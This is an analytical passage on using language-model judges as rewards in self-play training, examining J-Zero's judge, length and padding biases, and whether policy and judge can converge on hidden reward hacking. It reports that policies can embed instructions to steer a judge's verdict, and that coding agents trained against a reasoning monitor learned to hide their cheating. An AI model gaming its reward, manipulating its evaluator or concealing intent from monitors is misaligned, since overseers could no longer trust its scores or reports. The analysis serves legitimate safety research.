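Unlike the small discriminators used in control, a language-model judge begins with broad knowledge, which helps it recognise good answers that are missing from its training labels. On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the J-Zero Judge scored 92.6% before the loop began and 94.0% after ten iterations. The Judge started as an off-the-shelf reward model, and nearly all of its general ability came from that earlier training. The "zero data" in the paper's full title therefore describes only the loop.

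A judge's prior knowledge does not guarantee a useful reward. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a fixed critic, the policy scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, barely above the 56.3% it scored without a critic. The policy reached 58.6% after they fine-tuned the critic on another model's verdicts and had it assess slices of the policy's reasoning.

A reward from a language model also inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic preferences, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains. These biases may be hard to correct if the policy comes from the same model and shares them. The judge may then approve errors the policy already makes, even if the policy never searches for an exploit. A policy that writes text can also influence the judge in a way that a walker can't, by including instructions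 to the judge in its answer. The survey describes experiments in which such instructions controlled a judge's verdict, though they were devised by attackers and not by a policy in training.

Updating a judge can reduce a bias it inherited. RM-Bench includes hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, and easy pairs, in which it has the more elaborate one. Over ten iterations, the J-Zero Judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on the easy ones. The judge appears to rely less on style than it did before, even though its training labels included nothing about it.

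### A different ambiguity in the reward

In control, many rewards explain the same expert behavior, and some of them fail when the environment's dynamics change. For a model that writes a single answer, the dynamics cannot change, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. Some of the ambiguity about the reward is also harmless. If a judge adds 5 to its score for every answer to one prompt, GRPO removes the 5 when it subtracts the group's average. Reward shaping over a complete answer cancels in the same way if every finished answer has the same potential and there is no discounting. The ambiguity matters again when a system compares scores across prompts or adds up scores for separate steps.

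J-Zero compares prompts. Its Judge gives a task x and an answer y a raw score J(x, y) and trains with the same pairwise loss as GAD's discriminator:

−log σ( J(x, better answer) − J(x, worse answer) )

Adding a constant to every score for one task leaves this loss unchanged, so the training pairs do not determine the constant. Suppose three answers have raw scores of 0, 1 and 2, which σ converts into rewards of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. If the Judge adds 5 to each raw score, the rewards become 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. This barely changes the Solver's training, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and the answers keep their order and similar relative scores.

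However, the Challenger's reward is 1 minus the average of these rewards, before a penalty for repetitive tasks. That reward falls from 0.30 to 0.003, although the answers are no better. The constant also affects which tasks the Solver trains on. The system selects the tasks with the widest spread of rewards, and the constant reduces the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.002. The Challenger may therefore learn to write tasks that the Judge scores low for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The Judge's earlier training probably keeps its scores for different tasks roughly comparable, but the updates do not directly correct scores that drift.

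Scoring each step separately can bring back the bias towards length. If a judge adds 0.1 to every step's score and training sums the scores, a 30-step solution gains 2 more points than a 10-step one. Subtracting the group's average doesn't remove this difference. The AIRL-S formula has the same weakness. If the policy solves a question 40% of the time, each step taken after a correct ending is certain receives log(1/0.4), or 0.92, even if it adds nothing. Jin and colleagues report that their learned reward led to longer responses than a correctness reward alone, and count this as an advantage. Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra length may have been useful reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate useful steps from padding.

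Averaging scores removes the incentive to collect more of them, but it can still reward padding. In Liu and colleagues' method, one unsound slice out of ten gives an average of 0.90. Adding ten slices of trivial but sound reasoning raises the average to 0.95 without fixing the error. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which models that score reasoning steps gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

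### Can policy and judge converge on a hidden exploit?

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other until they reach "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". Both would appear stable, but the judge would be approving answers that exploit a fault it had stopped detecting or had never detected. Their survey recommends outside preference data or an evaluator that searches for the policy's exploits.

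The evidence the survey cites supports parts of this account. In one study, a language model that monitored the written reasoning of coding agents caught reward hacking more effectively than a monitor that saw only their actions. When the researchers trained agents partly on the monitor's verdict, the agents kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions. This is good evidence that training against a monitor can produce concealment. As the survey describes it, though, only the agents adapted, so the study does not show two adapting models converging on a shared exploit.

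The survey also cites URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and evaluator, as evidence that training only on self-generated rewards often doesn't produce a reliable evaluator. This supports the recommendation to use outside data, but an unreliable evaluator does not necessarily indicate a stable, hidden exploit. A third study found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

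Among the systems above, J-Zero has the fewest outside checks on its Judge during training, so a shared exploit seems most likely there. Yet its Judge improved on RM-Bench, and its Solver scored higher on mathematics problems with known answers. These gains would be hard to explain if training had generally collapsed into exploitation. The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks, because other language models graded them and may share the Judge's blind spots. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge trained with the policy may drift towards overly positive verdicts, but the accuracy gains they report do not measure how often their judge approves faulty reasoning.

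The warning is therefore plausible, and the toy model shows how a loop could preserve a mistaken preference, but none of this evidence demonstrates the full equilibrium. A direct test would track the judge's scores and an independent measure of quality during the same run. The survey's description would fit if the scores stayed high while the independent measure fell, and further updates to the judge did not close the gap.
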